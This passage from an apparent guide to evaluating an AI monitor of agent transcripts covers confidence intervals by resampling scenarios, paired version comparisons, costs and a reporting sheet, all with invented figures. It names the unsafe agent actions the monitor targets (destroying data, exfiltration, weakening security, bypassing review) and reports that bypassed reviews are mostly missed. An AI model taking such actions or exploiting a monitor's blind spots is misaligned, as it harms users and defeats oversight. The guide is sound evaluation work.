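| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Collecting ten times as many transcripts from the same 30 scenarios would add almost no information, while doubling the number of scenarios would nearly double the information without any more labeling. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend using more tasks and repeating each one fewer times.

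### Resampling whole scenarios

The company can calculate a confidence interval without assuming any particular correlation. A program draws 30 scenarios at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten transcripts of each scenario it draws and calculates recall. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. For version 3, the interval is about 53% to 78%, more than twice as wide as the one calculated by treating the transcripts as independent.

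Ignoring such groups is a common mistake in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reanalyzed results on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between samples.

In ordinary traffic, version 3 raised 86 alerts during the test week. Of these, 9 were for unsafe sessions, 4 were disputed and 73 were false alarms. The false alarm rate was 0.037%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.029% to 0.046% if the sessions are independent. But one nightly job could set off the same false alarm every night, so here too the testers should resample whole jobs or users.

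### Comparing the two versions

Version 2 flagged 174 of the 300 unsafe transcripts, or 58%, with an interval of about 47% to 69%. That interval overlaps heavily with version 3's, so the difference of 8 percentage points might seem to be luck.

However, both versions were tested on the same transcripts, and they mostly did poorly on the same scenarios. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one version's result from the other's within each scenario. The 30 differences range from −1 to 3 transcripts, and version 3 did better in 18 scenarios, worse in 4 and equally well in 8. Resampling these differences gives an interval of 4 to 12 points. If the two versions had been tested on different sets of 30 scenarios, the interval would have been about −9 to 25 points.

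Mustahsan and colleagues suggest comparing two agents with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two disagree. The test assumes that all cases are independent, so resampling scenarios is safer here.

Before a test, the company can also estimate the smallest difference that it would probably detect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives a formula that reduces to this for 30 scenarios:

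smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.9 × *s* / √30

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between scenarios, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. With the invented counts, *s* is 11.3 points and the detectable difference is about 6 points. A pilot test with a few scenarios would give a rough value of *s*.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that resamples whole groups, runs paired tests and corrects for multiple comparisons, so testers don't need to write their own statistics software. Its paired tests treat each case as independent, so the company should enter each scenario's average as one case.

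### Results by kind of harm

All of these results are invented. The first three columns of percentages are recall on the generated cases:

| Kind of harm | Version 3 (95% interval) | Version 2 | Keyword list | Past incidents flagged by version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | 80% (66–92%) | 65% | 39% | 11 of 14 |
| Sending data outside | 90% (80–98%) | 80% | 15% | 6 of 7 |
| Weakening security | 53% (25–80%) | 41% | 9% | 4 of 8 |
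| Bypassing review | 36% (12–61%) | 41% | 40% | 4 of 11 |
| All | 66% (53–78%) | 58% | 26% | 25 of 40 |

Version 3 missed most bypassed reviews in both test sets. It did no better on them than the keyword list, probably because forced changes and skipped checks leave commands in the transcript that a keyword list can match. It also flagged fewer of these sessions than version 2, though only four fewer. Each kind of harm has only seven or eight scenarios, so the intervals are wide, and they should probably be wider still, because resampling so few scenarios tends to make intervals too narrow.

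Version 3 flagged 14 of the 36 disputed cases, so counting them all as unsafe would lower its recall only from 66% to 63%. It also flagged 17 (19%) of the 90 safe transcripts in which the user had authorized a risky action. That is far above the rate at which it flags ordinary traffic, so it still has trouble recognizing permission.

These results justify the following statement:

In one week of ordinary traffic, version 3 of the monitor raised 86 alerts from 200,000 sessions. At the same threshold, it flagged 25 of 40 past incidents and 66% of 300 unsafe sessions generated from 30 scenarios (95% interval 53% to 78%). Its detection rate on the generated sessions was 8 percentage points higher than version 2's (95% interval 4 to 12), but we found no improvement in detecting bypassed reviews.

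They do not justify this one:

> Version 3 catches two-thirds of our agents' unsafe actions.

The 66% depends on which scenarios the testers wrote and how many they wrote for each kind of harm. The past incidents are real, but they include only harm that somebody noticed. Nobody read the unflagged sessions from ordinary traffic, so the company doesn't know how many of them were unsafe. It would be a mistake to divide the week's 9 confirmed cases by 66% to estimate that agents misbehave about 14 times a week, because the monitor may catch a different share of unsafe sessions in ordinary traffic.

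The company can reasonably switch to version 3, perhaps keeping the keyword list for bypassed reviews if reviewers have time for the extra alerts. Once the developers have studied the misses, they will need new scenarios to test version 4.

### What the design costs and what a small team can omit

Most of the expense is labor. Two labelers each read 552 transcripts: 336 generated transcripts that are unsafe or disputed, 90 safe ones, 40 incidents and 86 alerts. At ten minutes per transcript, they need 184 hours combined, or about 23 working days. Writing 30 scenarios at half a day each takes another 15 days, and the policy, analysis and report might take 5. The total is 43 working days, or about a month for two people.

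If the monitor costs 2 cents per transcript, running version 3 on two weeks of traffic costs $8,000, and the five runs on the smaller sets cost less than $50. Similarly, Block's 18 scanner runs took about two hours and $18, while labeling a useful set of programs takes weeks.

A small team could make these savings:

- Use three unsafe transcripts per scenario instead of ten. This saves 70 hours of reading, and the remaining 90 transcripts are still worth about 45 independent ones.
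- Run the monitor on 40,000 ordinary transcripts instead of 200,000, after setting the threshold on a similar number. With 15 false alarms, the interval for the false alarm rate would be about 0.02% to 0.06%, which is too wide to show that the rate is below 0.05% but enough to detect a flood of alerts.
- Have a second person label only the incidents, the alerts and a random fifth of the generated cases.
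- Repeat runs only on the past incidents.

If even this is too much work, the team can skip the generated cases. Reading 40 incidents and 86 alerts takes one person about three days. This shows whether the monitor catches known problems without raising too many alerts, but it can't reveal weaknesses that no incident has exposed. The written claim, the separate traffic for setting thresholds and the keyword list take little time, so no team should omit them.

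### A one-page reporting sheet

OWASP recognizes a published result only if others can easily reproduce it. Applied to an agent monitor, its rules on versions, settings and steps would require a report to name the exact model, give the model's instructions and inputs, list any changes to the policy, and provide the commands and the version of the labels.

Vendors can easily publish much of this. Fluid Attacks provides the software package, settings file and commands behind its perfect OWASP score. ZAP, a free web scanner, lists the outcome of every test case, including the 27 of 251 command injection cases it got wrong. A company can't publish private transcripts, but it can describe each scenario and give the counts so outsiders can recalculate the intervals. Miller also recommends stating the number of groups next to the number of cases.

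The invented company's sheet might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3 flags more unsafe sessions than version 2 at no more than 100 alerts per 200,000 sessions |
| Harms covered | Destroying data, sending data outside, weakening security, bypassing review |
| Monitor | Version 3, frozen November 1, 2026; exact model name and instructions attached |
| Input and timing | Complete transcript, after the session ends |
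| Changes to default rules | None since the freeze |
| Threshold | Set on traffic from November 2–8 to give 80 alerts per 200,000 sessions |
| Generated cases | 300 unsafe transcripts from 30 scenarios; 90 safe ones with permission |
| Past incidents | 40 of 61; excluded 13 used in development and 8 found only by version 2 |
| Ordinary traffic | 200,000 sessions, November 16–22 |
| Labels | Two people, policy attached; 36 disputed generated cases reported separately |
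| Rule for a hit | Any flag in an unsafe session |
| Alerts in ordinary traffic | 86: 9 unsafe, 4 disputed, 73 false |
| Recall on generated cases | 66% (53–78%, resampling scenarios); results by kind of harm attached |
| Recall on past incidents | 25 of 40 |
| Flags on authorized risky actions | 17 of 90 |
| Baselines on generated cases | Version 2: 58%; keyword list: 26% |
| Repeated runs | Five; recall 65–67%; 36 of 300 verdicts changed |
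| Who ran the test | The company's own staff; first test of version 3 on these cases |
| Not tested | Misses in ordinary traffic, reviewers' decisions, time to respond |
| To repeat the test | Commands, scoring program, label version and counts for each scenario attached |
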